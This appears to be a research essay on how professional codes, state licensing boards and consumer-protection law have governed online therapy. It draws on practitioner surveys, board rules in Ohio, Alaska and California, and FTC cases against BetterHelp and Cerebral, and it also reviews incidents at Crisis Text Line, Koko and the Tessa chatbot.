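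*Distance Counseling* (Centore, 2006) surveyed 1,863 Christian counsellors about counselling by e-mail, chat, telephone and video, using a 148-item questionnaire. Overall, they saw somewhat more disadvantages than advantages. The more favourable respondents tended to be non-professionals, to be skilled with technology or to have too few local clients for a full-time practice. Centore examined these characteristics one at a time in exploratory tests, so the association with non-professional status could partly reflect something else, such as a shortage of clients. The sample was also unusual, because churches use lay counsellors more than most employers do. But if the pattern held more widely, the people keenest to work online included many whom no professional body could discipline.

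### What practitioners said they did

NBCC designed its 1998 survey to collect this information. In *Announcing Standards and Survey for Internet Mental Health Services*, Guilbert and Clawson (1998) promised that results would be "posted and published". The form warned that answers might appear on the internet for anyone to read, which probably discouraged even anonymous respondents from admitting that they sent unencrypted messages. Holmes and colleagues reviewed the field about two decades later and did not mention the survey.

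The surveys they do review suggest that for a long time the rules concerned a small minority:

- VandenBos and Williams (2000) surveyed 569 members of APA and found that only 2 per cent used any form of telehealth other than the telephone.
- Centore and Milacci (2008) surveyed 854 mental health professionals, of whom 28 per cent used e-mail to provide services, 5 per cent text chat and 1 per cent video.
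- Cipolletta and Mocellin (2018) found that 18 per cent of 289 respondents in Italy counselled online, most often by video.

In the autumn of 2016, Holmes and colleagues sent a survey to a random sample of 3,000 members of the American Counseling Association and received 218 replies, a response rate of 7.4 per cent. Twenty-four respondents (11 per cent) offered some kind of online counselling, and 20 of all the respondents had received formal training in it. At least four were therefore counselling online without formal training, and more if some of the trained respondents did not offer it. With so few replies, these figures are only a rough guide to the association's 55,782 members.

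In the same survey, 132 respondents used technology to keep in touch with clients, half of them by e-mail and about 41 per cent by text message. At least 108 of them did not offer online counselling, so they would not have advertised it on a website. This may matter more than the previous result, because auditors looking for online therapists would have missed these practitioners, yet their messages could expose a client's affairs just as easily.

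The pandemic then moved whole workforces online at short notice, often before anyone had trained them. During the first lockdown, *Training is not enough* surveyed all 3,570 clinicians at five Dutch centres for child and adolescent psychiatry, and 1,065 responded. Of these, 91 per cent had treated patients remotely in the previous two weeks, but only 44 per cent reported any training for it.

In *Psychologists' experiences with telepsychology during the COVID-19 pandemic in South Africa*, 64.5 per cent of psychologists felt able to handle the ethical problems of remote work and 62.3 per cent thought they could screen for clients at risk, but fewer (51.8 per cent) felt equipped to deal with security. Although their guidelines came from a statutory regulator, the Health Professions Council of South Africa, only 28.6 per cent considered them adequate, while 31.6 per cent were neutral.

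*Therapists Make the Switch to Telepsychology to Safely Continue Treating Their Patients* cites earlier research in which about half of psychologists rated their own skills in managing online emergencies inadequate. About 40 per cent said they had too little training or education in telehealth, and around 90 per cent thought practitioners should train in its clinical, legal or ethical issues.

A lack of formal training does not prove a breach. APA's ethics code also accepts supervision or study, so a therapist who spent a weekend reading the guidelines might have met its requirement. The surveys measured training and confidence, whereas NBCC's 1998 questionnaire included direct questions about encryption and backup counsellors. Answers to those questions are better evidence of what practitioners did, though some may have been flattering.

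Ignorance of the problems probably doesn't explain the gaps on websites either. In *Marriage and Family Counselors' Perceived Ethical Issues Related to Online Therapy*, 226 counsellors, students and supervisors named drawbacks of online work involving confidentiality, crises, licensing and liability, training, and the effect on the therapeutic relationship. Apart from the last, these are much the same subjects that the professional bodies had covered in their rules. The psychotherapists in *Psychotherapists' Ethical Dilemmas Regarding Online and Face-to-Face Psychotherapy During the COVID-19 Pandemic* went into more detail. They could not control where a client took the call, for instance, and some worried about unwanted recording but did not want to seem distrustful.

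Much of this later research asks people about their experiences rather than inspecting websites. *Exploring User Perspectives of and Ethical Experiences With Teletherapy Apps* comes closer to an audit. It compared 3,268 app-store reviews of services such as BetterHelp and Talkspace with the ethical guidelines for mental health professionals. About 35 per cent of the reviews commented on the therapists' professionalism. Reviewers can describe how a therapist treated them, which a website audit cannot show, but they choose whether to post and would seldom know how a company stored their messages.

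### How much can a website show?

Whether a missing statement counts as a breach depends on the rule. NBCC required counsellors' websites to link to licensing boards, so a counsellor covered by the standards whose site lacked the link broke the rule. A missing statement about encryption is weaker evidence of a breach, because the counsellor may have encrypted messages without saying so on the site, or explained the risks in a consent form given to clients after they enquired. Recupero and Rainey read only freely accessible pages and did not contact the providers, so they would not have seen such a form.

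Some rules explicitly allowed later disclosure. Hancock and colleagues note that APA's code let psychologists raise certain matters "as early as is feasible" in the relationship, including fees and what to do in a crisis or if the technology fails. A psychologist who covered all this in the first session would have complied with the code but could still have scored badly on a website checklist.

A website can also make a practitioner's conduct look better than it is. It can display a hotline number, a privacy policy and a list of exclusions while its owner takes a week to answer a client in distress. Websites therefore can't be used to estimate even the minimum amount of good or bad conduct. They show only how much a client could learn before making contact, and by that measure, compliance was low whenever researchers checked sites against a code or guideline.

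The 2005 and 2019 figures do not form a trend because they measure different things on different sets of sites. In 2005, 38.2 per cent of sites stated where providers were licensed. In 2019, 39 per cent was the average score across 38 items. Both samples happened to contain 55 sites. Recupero and Rainey called their limit arbitrary and expected the results of such a search to change from month to month, or even day to day.

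An audit's results also depend on which guidelines it uses. *Consensus Among International Ethical Guidelines*, a review of 19 sets of guidelines for therapy by video, classed a recommendation as firm if at least ten sets agreed on it. Only 11 recommendations qualified, none of them on professional boundaries, and another 123 were listed as tentative. An audit that tested only the 11 firm recommendations might therefore produce a quite different score from one that tested 38 items from a single association's guidelines. The American Psychological Association has since replaced the guidelines that Fiene and colleagues used, so a team repeating their audit today would have to decide whether to keep the old list or write a new one.

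These figures don't show what websites would have looked like if the professional bodies had written no rules. Low compliance could mean that the rules had no effect, or that they improved standards that had been even lower. To find out which, researchers would need to score the same sites before and after a code appeared, or compare certificate holders with similar counsellors whom the code did not cover. There would be a baseline if NBCC's task force had scored the websites it reviewed before 1997 in the way Heinlen and colleagues later did.

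The rules may also have influenced which practitioners went online. Lazuras and Dokou (2016), as cited by Holmes and colleagues, found that counsellors with stronger ethical concerns were less inclined to work online. In Cipolletta and Mocellin's Italian survey, confusion about ethical and legal questions was the biggest factor in whether practitioners would consider an online practice. Detailed guidance might have reassured some of these people, but a long list of duties might equally have confirmed their doubts.

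Audits of online therapists leave out cautious counsellors who read the standards and decided not to work online. Their decision may have spared some clients poor care, but it also left more of the market to less scrupulous practitioners. Fiene and colleagues seem to have had this problem in mind. After reporting that most websites disclosed little, they urged more providers to consider offering telehealth so that the growing number of people seeking therapy online would have more qualified practitioners to choose from.

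## Who could enforce the rules, and what did law add?

In the late 1990s, a client could take a complaint about an online therapist to a professional body, a certifier, a licensing board or a court. Insurers could also pressure practitioners by refusing to cover online work or pay for it. Pergament's *Internet Psychotherapy* (1998), one of the first legal studies of the subject, examined most of these routes and found weaknesses in each one it examined.

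### Who could act on a breach

According to Pergament, APA's Ethics Committee extended a 1993 statement on telephone psychotherapy to cover the internet in 1995, two years before it issued the better-known version. But the committee could discipline only APA's members. Pergament called NBCC's 1997 standards "purely aspirational", because they were voluntary and NBCC had provided no way to put the safeguards into practice. That is a little harsh, since NBCC evidently expected to review ethics cases against its own certificate holders, but it is accurate for everyone else.

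Licensing boards had more power, though Pergament doubted that they could use it. No state had yet revised its professional regulations to cover mental health care over the internet, and Pergament argued that an agency without a specific regulation would find it difficult to control internet therapists. This seems too pessimistic about cases where the agency had licensed the therapist. The California Board of Psychology later described telepsychology, in its *Standards of Practice for Telehealth Regulation Advisory*, as a mode of delivery, subject to all the standards that apply to the service itself. On that view, a board could always have disciplined a psychologist for incompetent therapy by e-mail, although it had no agreed description of what competent e-mail therapy looked like.

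Rules were harder to enforce against therapists in other states. Most state statutes allowed the authorities to prosecute someone who treated residents without the state's licence, but Pergament cites survey articles showing that they rarely did. Minnesota's attorney general was firmer, warning in an internet notice that people outside the state who knowingly sent information into Minnesota were subject to its courts if they broke its laws. Such a notice takes little effort to issue, but it probably worries careful therapists more than anonymous ones.

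Courts had already given therapists duties that were hard to carry out online. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist he intended to kill his former girlfriend, and then killed her. The court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning them or calling the police. Most courts that later considered the question agreed, but a minority thought therapists had too little control over outpatients to owe such a duty.

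A therapist who knew a client only by an e-mail address might owe this duty but not know which police force to call. Reporting child abuse was difficult for the same reason, because a report typically had to include the child's name and address.

Some online therapists tried to limit their exposure with disclaimers that excluded suicidal or violent clients. Pergament pointed out that a client could still reveal a threat after being accepted, and doubted the disclaimers were valid. It is generally against public policy for a health care provider to make patients give up negligence claims in advance. Lawsuits could eventually have settled what online therapists owed their clients, but only after someone had suffered serious harm, and other clients would have gone unprotected while the case went through the courts.

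Liability insurers can influence practitioners before anything goes wrong. The National Board for Certified Counselors told counsellors in both versions of its internet standards to check whether their policies covered online work. A counsellor without cover might have to pay damages personally, which is a good reason for someone with a house and an established practice to be careful, but less of a threat to someone the client cannot find.

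Health insurers and public programmes can attach conditions to payment, but they had little influence over early online therapy because clients mostly paid for it themselves. Pergament reports that in 1998 no managed care organisation had announced a scheme for internet psychotherapy, and online therapists advertised their services as a way to avoid managed care. Payers mattered more by 2013. The American Psychological Association's *Guidelines for the Practice of Telepsychology* (2013) cited increasing payment for telehealth by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and by private industry as one reason psychologists needed national guidelines. The guidelines also noted that a bill may show which technology the psychologist used, which would let a payer refuse claims for a medium it did not accept.

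### California's early law and a federal proposal

California, which Pergament considered the leader in telemedicine licensing, passed a telemedicine law in 1996, the year before NBCC adopted its standards. The law applied to health care by interactive audio, video or data communications. Telemedicine projects at the time typically connected rural patients with specialists in large cities. The law did not cover most online therapy because it explicitly excluded telephone conversations and e-mail between practitioner and patient, and e-mail was the main medium of online therapy.

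Pergament wanted the federal government to fill the gap. Practitioners with a state licence would take further training, partly under supervision, to earn an internet licence as well. They would have to encrypt their exchanges with patients. A public data bank would list their credentials and any complaints against them. A national data bank of malpractice and disciplinary actions already existed, but consumers could not search it. Pergament would respect the states' traditional role by letting any state "hold out" and ban internet therapists from treating its residents.

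Congress did not create such a licence. Over the next two decades, state boards wrote their own rules, and several drew on documents that professional bodies had already published.

### From voluntary text to board rule

Ohio's board for counsellors, social workers and family therapists was early to regulate online practice, filing a new rule on "electronic service delivery" in June 2009 as part of the Ohio Administrative Code's *Standards of practice and professional conduct* (2009). The rule does not mention NBCC, but much of its wording is almost identical to that of NBCC's revised internet standards. Both require counsellors to identify "an appropriately trained professional who can provide local assistance", and both call for links to certification bodies and licensing boards "to facilitate consumer protection". Both refer to "impostor concerns", an unusual phrase in legislation.

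Ohio made several of the borrowed rules stricter. It required encryption three years before NBCC, which still asked for it "whenever possible". Practitioners also had to hold an initial meeting face to face, or by video, to verify the client's identity, and they needed the client's signed consent before they could begin. Their websites had to link to the board's licence verification page, so a client could check a therapist's credentials without relying on a volunteer such as Ainsworth.

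Alaska gave an entire NBCC document legal force through what lawyers call adoption by reference, in which a regulation names an outside document and makes it binding without reprinting it. The state legislature had protected counsellors from discipline for treating people remotely if they met certain conditions, including requirements set by the licensing board. It also told the board to establish standards of care. In August 2018 a draft rule, the Alaska Board of Professional Counselors' *Technology-Assisted Distance Professional Services* (2018), proposed adopting NBCC's distance policy of February 2016 "as the standard of practice". The final version, in the Alaska Administrative Code's *Distance professional services* (2019), dropped that phrase but still adopted the policy. It took effect on 10 November 2019.

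A private certifier's policy therefore came to bind every licensed counsellor in Alaska, including those who had never held its certificate. The Alaska Division of Corporations, Business and Professional Licensing's *Statutes and Regulations Professional Counselors* (2024) lists violating a regulation among the grounds for discipline, so the board can sanction a counsellor who ignores the policy.

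The policy was not written as a state regulation, and parts of it do not match Alaska's other rules. It requires counsellors to follow all the other rules of the National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC), including its code of ethics, but Alaska's regulations name the American Mental Health Counselors Association's code as the one for the state's counsellors. NBCC requires counsellors to keep records for at least five years, while Alaska requires seven years after treatment ends. The state board's regulations prevail in a conflict, so counsellors have to read both the policy and the regulations to know what the law is. Because the regulation names the February 2016 version of the policy, a later NBCC revision would not bind Alaskan counsellors until the state board amended its rule.

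The Alaskan board also added duties of its own. Counsellors must complete six hours of relevant training before offering distance services, and they need a safety plan that names someone the client trusts who is available during sessions. In 1997 NBCC had wanted a professional counsellor on call in the client's region. In a remote village, a relative or neighbour is much easier to find than a counsellor, though presumably less able to handle a psychiatric emergency.

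Alaska's family therapy board had made a similar choice in June 2019, according to *12 Alaska Admin. Code § 19.410* (2019). The board adopted guidelines from the national association of family therapy regulators, which is a group of licensing authorities rather than a professional body.

California's psychology board used APA's guidelines more loosely. In 2011 the legislature asked the board whether online practice required new legislation or regulations, and the board said it was researching the matter. The board's papers included APA's guidelines in October 2013 and February 2014, but the board did not commit to writing regulations until 2016. Its committee then considered the guidelines together with principles from the association of psychology boards. The resulting rule took effect on 10 August 2021.

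Much of California's rule covers the same topics as APA's 2013 guidelines, but the rule is binding. Psychologists must obtain and document consent that covers data storage, technical failure, insurance and risks to confidentiality, and they must judge whether telehealth suits each client. The rule is less demanding on emergencies. The guidelines advised psychologists to prepare a plan if the client's area lacked emergency resources. The rule requires them to consider whether local emergency care is accessible when deciding whether telehealth is appropriate, but does not expressly require a plan.

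The American Psychological Association's 2024 revision added a disclaimer about regulatory action. The corresponding passage in the 2013 version, which California's board had used for roughly that purpose, had no such disclaimer.

Rule-making also gave people outside the California Board of Psychology a chance to find mistakes. The board's August 2020 proposal tied some telehealth to a client's residence in California and was unclear about whether it covered trainees. The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2021) summarises the replies. At one college, supervised trainees provided virtually all student therapy. A psychologist at UCLA treated athletes who were not legal residents of California and travelled to other states for games. Others feared that questions about residence would deter undocumented clients. The board removed the residence test and made clear that the rule covered trainees. It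 also deleted a clause on discipline because it could already punish a breach of the rule as unprofessional conduct.

The board has since proposed to amend the rule, in the California Board of Psychology's *Standards of Practice for Telehealth Services* (2026).

Kansas shows that a regulator can post a code on its website without adopting it. NBCC's distance policy appears on the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's *Professional Counseling Advisory Committee* page because it was one of the papers for the committee's April 2023 meeting. At its previous meeting, in February, the committee had supported new telehealth rules based on the American Counseling Association's code, according to the board's *Professional Counselor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). It also wanted counsellors to disclose their telehealth training, physical location and expected response time. Two years later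 the board was still comparing conduct rules for seven occupations, in its *Unprofessional Conduct Cross Walk with BSRB Recommendation for May 12, 2025* (2025).

| Board | Professional or regulators' text it used | What it did | Is the text itself binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio: counsellors, social workers, family therapists | NBCC's revised internet standards, apparently | Filed a rule with closely similar wording in 2009 | Only the parts that appear in the rule |
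| Alaska: family therapists | Regulators' association guidelines of 2016 | Adopted them by reference in June 2019 | Yes |
| Alaska: counsellors | NBCC's distance policy of 2016 | Adopted it by reference in November 2019 | Yes, unless it conflicts with the board's regulations |
| California: psychologists | APA's 2013 guidelines and the psychology boards' principles | Considered both, then wrote its own rule, in force from August 2021 | No |
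| Kansas: counsellors | The American Counseling Association's code and NBCC's distance policy | Discussed them in 2023 | Not as of May 2025 |

Some boards regulated telehealth without relying on a professional body's text about it. South Dakota Legislature's *Standards for counseling through electronic means* (2020), in force since October 2020, applies the state's existing ethical requirements for counsellors and federal health privacy rules to electronic counselling. Failure to follow them may count as unprofessional conduct. APA took a similar approach when it applied its general ethics code to the internet, but a breach of the South Dakota rule can lead to discipline by a licensing board.

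### Practice across state lines

Professional bodies could only advise practitioners to check the law in both places, but boards could decide which clients their licensing rules protected. Ohio's 2009 rule required an Ohio licence for anyone who treated "Ohio citizens" remotely. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Standards of practice and professional conduct* (2018) instead requires one for treating people "physically present in Ohio". The old wording arguably left out a student from Florida at an Ohio college and included an Ohioan spending the winter in Florida. The newer wording reverses both results. The California Code of Regulations' *Standards of Practice for Telehealth*, which covers counsellors, family therapists and clinical social workers, also goes by the client's physical location.

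Ohio and California also addressed enforcement across state lines by requiring their own licence holders to obey the law of the client's state. Midkiff and Wyatt had wondered how California could sanction a therapist in New York. The client's state may still be unable to do so in practice, but under rules like these the therapist's home board can treat a breach of that state's law as a breach of its own rules.

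The Children's Advocacy Institute, based at a California law school, objected that the psychology board's proposal unlawfully subordinated California law to the laws of other states. The board revised the text but kept the duty to comply with those laws. It also reserved the right to discipline a psychologist if another jurisdiction took legal action against them for this kind of practice. A client in Nevada could therefore benefit from California's rule if the authorities in either state learned what had happened.

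None of this gave a therapist permission to practise in another state. Many states temporarily waived licensing requirements for out-of-state practitioners during the pandemic in 2020, but a lasting solution required agreements between states. In its 2013 guidelines, APA had acknowledged that psychology had no mechanism for regulating practice across borders and predicted that it would develop one. That mechanism was PSYPACT, a compact from the association of psychology boards. Under it, a psychologist licensed in one member state can obtain authority to treat clients in others by telehealth.

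The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board reported that 96 psychologists with a Kansas home licence were using the compact for telehealth in December 2023, and another eight were using it for a limited number of days of in-person work. The compact does not help them with clients in California, which is not a member, as the California Board of Psychology reminds its own licence holders in its *Telehealth FAQ*.

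Counsellors have a separate compact, which was only starting to operate in the autumn of 2025. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board recorded then that the first two states had been due to start a couple of days earlier. Counsellors practising under the compact had to undergo a background check, which Kansas had never required for a counselling licence, and officials were looking into whether they needed to change a regulation. Counsellors also needed a 60-hour degree. These conditions concern general fitness and education, so they do little to ensure that a counsellor can handle an emergency by video.

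### A first draft of law, or a reason to wait?

Ohio and Alaska are good evidence that voluntary codes serve as a first draft of law. Professional bodies had spent years revising their rules as the technology changed, so boards could adopt wording that practitioners already knew and drop rules that had become outdated. If legislatures had written detailed rules in 1997, they might have required every online counsellor to find a colleague on call near the client, a duty that NBCC later replaced.

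Pergament favoured federal rules overall but gave other reasons for self-regulation. Strict regulation might deter therapists from experimenting, and some patients who were unable or unwilling to see a therapist in person might then get no help. Self-regulation also fitted the Clinton administration's policy of minimal government intervention in the internet, which it adopted after the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on indecent material online in 1997.

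The main objection is that codes made it easier for governments to wait. Ohio filed its rule 12 years after NBCC's first standards, and Alaska's counselling rule took effect 22 years after them. Drafting explains little of the delay. Alaska needed about 15 months to get from its August 2018 draft to a binding rule, and California needed almost exactly a year from public notice to enforcement. Having the codes to work from may have saved the boards some work, but it did not make them start early.

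It is harder to establish whether the codes caused the delay. California's board had APA's guidelines for more than two years before it committed to writing regulations, which is consistent with the objection. But the state's legislature had raised the issue in 2011, before those guidelines existed, and the board did not act quickly then either. For much of the period, surveys found few practitioners working online, so boards may have had more urgent business. In 2021 the California board asked for its rule to take effect as soon as possible, citing the pandemic.

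Waiting also hurt conscientious practitioners. Pergament reports that David Sommers, the pioneer of continuing online therapy, gave up online practice because of unresolved concerns about ethics, fees, confidentiality and legal issues. A clear rule might have kept him in the field, or at least confirmed that he was right to stop.

The laws that came later mostly covered the same people as the codes. The board rules in Ohio, Alaska and California govern licence holders. Alaska's statute restricts only the use of titles such as "professional counselor", and the state's licensing board acknowledges on its distance counselling page that it does "not have practice protection". Using a protected title without a licence is a crime there, and a third conviction is a felony. But someone who counsels Alaskans by video under a different title does not break that statute, and the NBCC policy that the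 board made binding does not apply to them.

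## What happened when companies ran the service?

A counsellor who set up an e-mail practice in 1997 usually wrote the privacy notice, chose the software and decided how quickly to reply. On a platform, a company makes many of these decisions. It recruits practitioners, matches them with clients and runs the software they use to communicate. BetterHelp, an American platform that opened in 2013, grew to more than 25,000 contracted therapists and took in over $720 million in 2021.

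Professional codes do not bind BetterHelp, which does not belong to a professional body or hold a licence. In its *Terms and Conditions* for clients, the company states that it "is not a healthcare entity" and that its therapists are not its employees or agents.

Under BetterHelp's *Independent Contractor Therapist Terms and Conditions* (2026), American therapists sign with a group of provider companies, for which BetterHelp supplies the technology, management and marketing. Therapists must stay licensed, follow their profession's ethical code and meet the standard of care of an in-person session. They may not hold sessions in a vehicle or with another person or a pet present. They are solely responsible for the treatment and must indemnify the companies if a client sues over it.

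BetterHelp can change the platform's features and its privacy policy without notice. The provider group sets therapists' pay and can change it, or stop sending a therapist clients, at any time. Therapists formally decide how many clients to accept and how long to treat them, but the group's control over pay and referrals probably influences both decisions.

### How a therapist can comply while the company does not

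The case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against BetterHelp shows how this division of responsibility can fail clients. The FTC enforces consumer protection law against companies. Its complaint, reprinted in Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising*, covers conduct from 2013 to 2020. BetterHelp settled without admitting or denying the allegations. If they are accurate, a conscientious psychologist on the platform in 2019 could have been in this position:

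1. A visitor opens the website and starts a questionnaire about depression, suicidal thoughts, medication and previous therapy. No therapist is involved yet. Beside the medication question, the company promises that the answers "will stay private between you and your counselor".
2. Tracking code on the page tells Facebook that the visitor has been in therapy before. It also sends an identifier that lets Facebook find the visitor's account.
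3. The visitor pays, and the company matches them with the psychologist.
4. The psychologist explains the risks to privacy, obtains consent, plans for emergencies and tells nobody what the client says. This is what APA asks of its members.
5. The client later learns about Facebook and complains to the licensing board. The board can examine the psychologist's conduct, but it has no licence to take away from the company.

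APA's later advice to reread vendors' data policies would not have helped in 2019, because BetterHelp's policy did not mention disclosing client data for advertising until September 2020. Asking the company might not have helped either. The FTC alleged that, after news reports in February 2020 about the data sharing, BetterHelp gave its customer service staff a script of false denials. It also alleged that senior employees made similar denials to organisations representing tens of thousands of users.

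BetterHelp's 2026 contract limits what a therapist who discovered such a problem today could say publicly. It forbids therapists to disparage the company in any medium or to discuss how they work on the platform without written approval. They may still report a suspected violation of law to a law-enforcement agency.

### BetterHelp and the Federal Trade Commission

Reporters at the news website Jezebel exposed the data sharing by downloading the app and using software to record what it sent out, which included signals to Facebook, Google, Snapchat and Pinterest. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary, they found that Facebook received metadata about every message, such as its timing, but not the contents.

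The FTC alleged that in October 2017 BetterHelp also uploaded the e-mail addresses of nearly 2 million current and former clients to Facebook, to show them advertisements asking them to refer their friends. The company had "hashed" the addresses, converting each one into a string of characters, but Facebook could match the strings to its own users. An address alone could reveal that someone had sought therapy, because BetterHelp collected addresses only from people who were seeking it.

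BetterHelp sent Facebook its users' answers about previous therapy under the label "AddToWishlist". In July 2018 the employee in charge of its Facebook advertising told Facebook what the label meant. The employee was a recent graduate who had never worked in marketing and had little training in protecting health information. No licensing law covers that job, although a mistake in it can expose the information of far more clients than any one therapist will treat.

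The FTC relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the complaint had eight counts. Six alleged deception, so they depended on what BetterHelp had told consumers or left out. The other two alleged unfairness and could have applied even if BetterHelp had promised nothing. They alleged that the company had failed to protect health information and to get express consent before using it.

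One deception count concerned a seal on BetterHelp's website that implied compliance with HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health records. No government agency or outside body had checked whether the company complied. The FTC does not enforce HIPAA, but it can act against a company that falsely claims certification under it. HIPAA did not cover hundreds of BetterHelp's therapists, and the FTC alleged that the company did not know which ones.

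BetterHelp curtailed the sharing in December 2020, while the FTC was investigating and more than two years before the settlement. The FTC announced the proposed order in March 2023, and the FTC made it final that July after reviewing 123 comments. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds, equal to about four days of its 2021 revenue. The conditions may matter more than the money:

- BetterHelp may not share health information for advertising, and needs express consent before sharing personal data with most outside companies for other purposes.
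- It must ask the companies that received data without consent to delete it.
- An independent assessor must review its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.
- It may not misrepresent whether it follows a privacy or compliance programme run by a government or a self-regulatory body.

The last condition gives a voluntary code some legal force. BetterHelp doesn't have to adopt a code, but the FTC can seek a civil penalty if the company falsely claims to follow one.

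### Cerebral, and a third lawsuit

Cerebral, an online mental health company, settled with the FTC in 2024. The FTC alleged that tracking tools on Cerebral's website and apps had sent nearly 3.2 million people's data, including names, prescriptions and medical histories, to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The FTC did not say who first noticed the data sharing.

Some of the other allegations involved much simpler technology. Cerebral mailed promotional cards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnosis. Former employees could still open patients' records for months after they left. Cancelling often took days, and the company kept charging patients in the meantime. Cerebral once introduced an easier cancellation button, but removed it after two weeks when cancellations rose.

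The case against Cerebral had a broader legal basis than BetterHelp's, including a law on automatically renewing online subscriptions and another on fraud in addiction treatment. Cerebral agreed to pay nearly $5.1 million for refunds, and only $2 million of a $10 million penalty because it could not afford the rest. It also accepted a permanent ban on using health information for most advertising. The settlement, which needed a court's approval, also required Cerebral to delete most data it did not need for care and to make cancellation easy.

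Kyle Robertson, Cerebral's former chief executive, did not settle. In June 2024 the government added another former Cerebral executive and the telehealth company Zealthy to the lawsuit, according to JD Supra. The FTC lists the case as pending.

In July 2026, after these settlements, the FTC joined regulators in California and Utah in suing Hims & Hers, a larger telehealth business, according to Law360's *FTC Says Hims & Hers Shares Health Data, Misleads Users*. They allege that it promised privacy but shared health data with Meta, Facebook's owner, and other advertising platforms. The company called the claims "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*). An FTC order binds only the company it names, so the agency has to proceed against one company at a time.

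### Crisis lines, peer support and a chatbot

In the other three cases, no licensed therapist treated the user. Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose trained volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. It shared anonymised data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a commercial affiliate. Loris used the data to develop software that helps customer service staff gauge a customer's mood, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Crisis Text Line was open about the arrangement. In an earlier post quoted by Truth or Fiction, it presented Loris as a way to fund charitable work and asked, "why sell t-shirts when you can sell the thing your organization does best?"

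Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns* says that Politico reported ethical concerns about Crisis Text Line sharing data with its for-profit company, Loris, on 28 January 2022, and that Crisis Text Line ended the sharing three days later. The main rules governing the sharing were the organisation's own privacy terms. Users had been shown these terms, but Silicon Republic reported doubts about whether people in crisis understood what they were accepting. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* says that the organisation had asked Loris to delete the data, and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020.

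Crisis Text Line's chief executive later defended the arrangement. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, Trujillo (2025), who had previously worked for an investor in Loris, maintains that the organisation never sold personally identifiable information and made no money from the relationship. Trujillo adds that an ethics board has overseen its in-house research since 2023. These points answer the charge of profiteering better than the question of consent.

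Koko, a free peer-support service, tested a language model in October 2022. People writing to someone in distress could ask OpenAI's GPT-3 for a draft, then edit, send or reject it. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Recipients rated these messages highly, and response times halved. Koko still ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile", according to its co-founder, Rob Morris.

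Morris drew criticism after he made the test public on Twitter in January 2023. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says users received the advice without explicit knowledge or consent. Morris told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding, because each message carried a note that it had been written with "Koko Bot". Even if that is right, labelling a message is not the same as asking for consent before sending it. Koko did not need or seek ethics board approval, which academic researchers would normally need for a similar experiment.

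The chatbot Tessa is the clearest example of how a company can undo a professional's decision. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist, helped build it for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. The team allowed it only prewritten replies because they thought AI was not ready for people with eating disorders. In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that could compose new answers.

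In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Tessa recommended a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA took the chatbot down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. At the time, the charity was closing its human helpline and promoting Tessa as a resource.

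NEDA said nobody had told it about the new feature, while Cass's chief executive said the contract covered it. Cass and Fitzsimmons-Craft also disagreed about an earlier complaint, from October 2022, about Tessa telling the head of another eating disorder charity to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said those words came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that the team had written them. A code for psychologists could have held Fitzsimmons-Craft to the original design, but it could not stop Cass from changing that design.

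| Case | Who exposed the problem | Main rule that applied | What ended the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterHelp | Reporters | Federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | The company curtailed it during the FTC's investigation |
| Cerebral | The FTC did not say | Federal consumer laws, including those on subscriptions and addiction treatment | The settlement banned it; the FTC gave no earlier end date |
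| Crisis Text Line | Reporters | Its own privacy terms | Public criticism |
| Koko | Its co-founder | No ethics review required | Koko's own decision, before the criticism |
| Tessa | Users with expert knowledge | NEDA's policy and its contract with Cass | NEDA withdrew the chatbot after a user published her concerns |

No ethics committee or licensing board appears in the accounts of how these problems ended, and no statutory regulator appears in those for the three services without licensed therapists. Public criticism worked quickly against two charities that depended on trust, but BetterHelp responded with denials and kept sharing data for about ten months.

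### The platforms' defence

Platforms can point out that they solved the problem of online therapists with missing or doubtful credentials, which the professional bodies never did. BetterHelp requires a licence or comparable credential, a relevant degree, three years' experience and 1,000 hours of practice, and says it accepts only 15 per cent of applicants. Checking credentials centrally is plainly more reliable than expecting each client to do so. None of the FTC's eight counts concerned therapists' qualifications. The 2016 finding that sites using independent contractors complied better with professional guidelines also supports their case.

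Companies also offer some continuity. Many early therapy sites vanished within months, whereas BetterHelp e-mails clients when their therapist leaves and offers them another. But the contract makes it harder for clients to stay with the therapist they know, because therapists may not take clients elsewhere unless it is clinically necessary. The provider group's own clinical team settles any dispute about whether a move is necessary.

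The case for wider access is based on price and scale. BetterHelp advertises sessions at $20 to $100, compared with $100 to $200 for in-person therapy without insurance. It added more than 641,000 American users in 2020, about four times as many as in 2019. These figures show that people wanted the service, but they don't measure how much it helped them. The company has cited a study that found its counselling as effective as face-to-face work, but the American Psychiatric Association notes that the study had no control group. BetterHelp's contract requires therapists to tell clients that the service is no substitute for seeing someone in person.

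BetterHelp defended the data sharing itself as "industry-standard practice", Fortune (2023) reported. The Cerebral case suggests that BetterHelp was at least not the only company doing it. Common practice can help define what is reasonable under APA's code, but a false promise of privacy is deceptive under consumer law however many companies make it.

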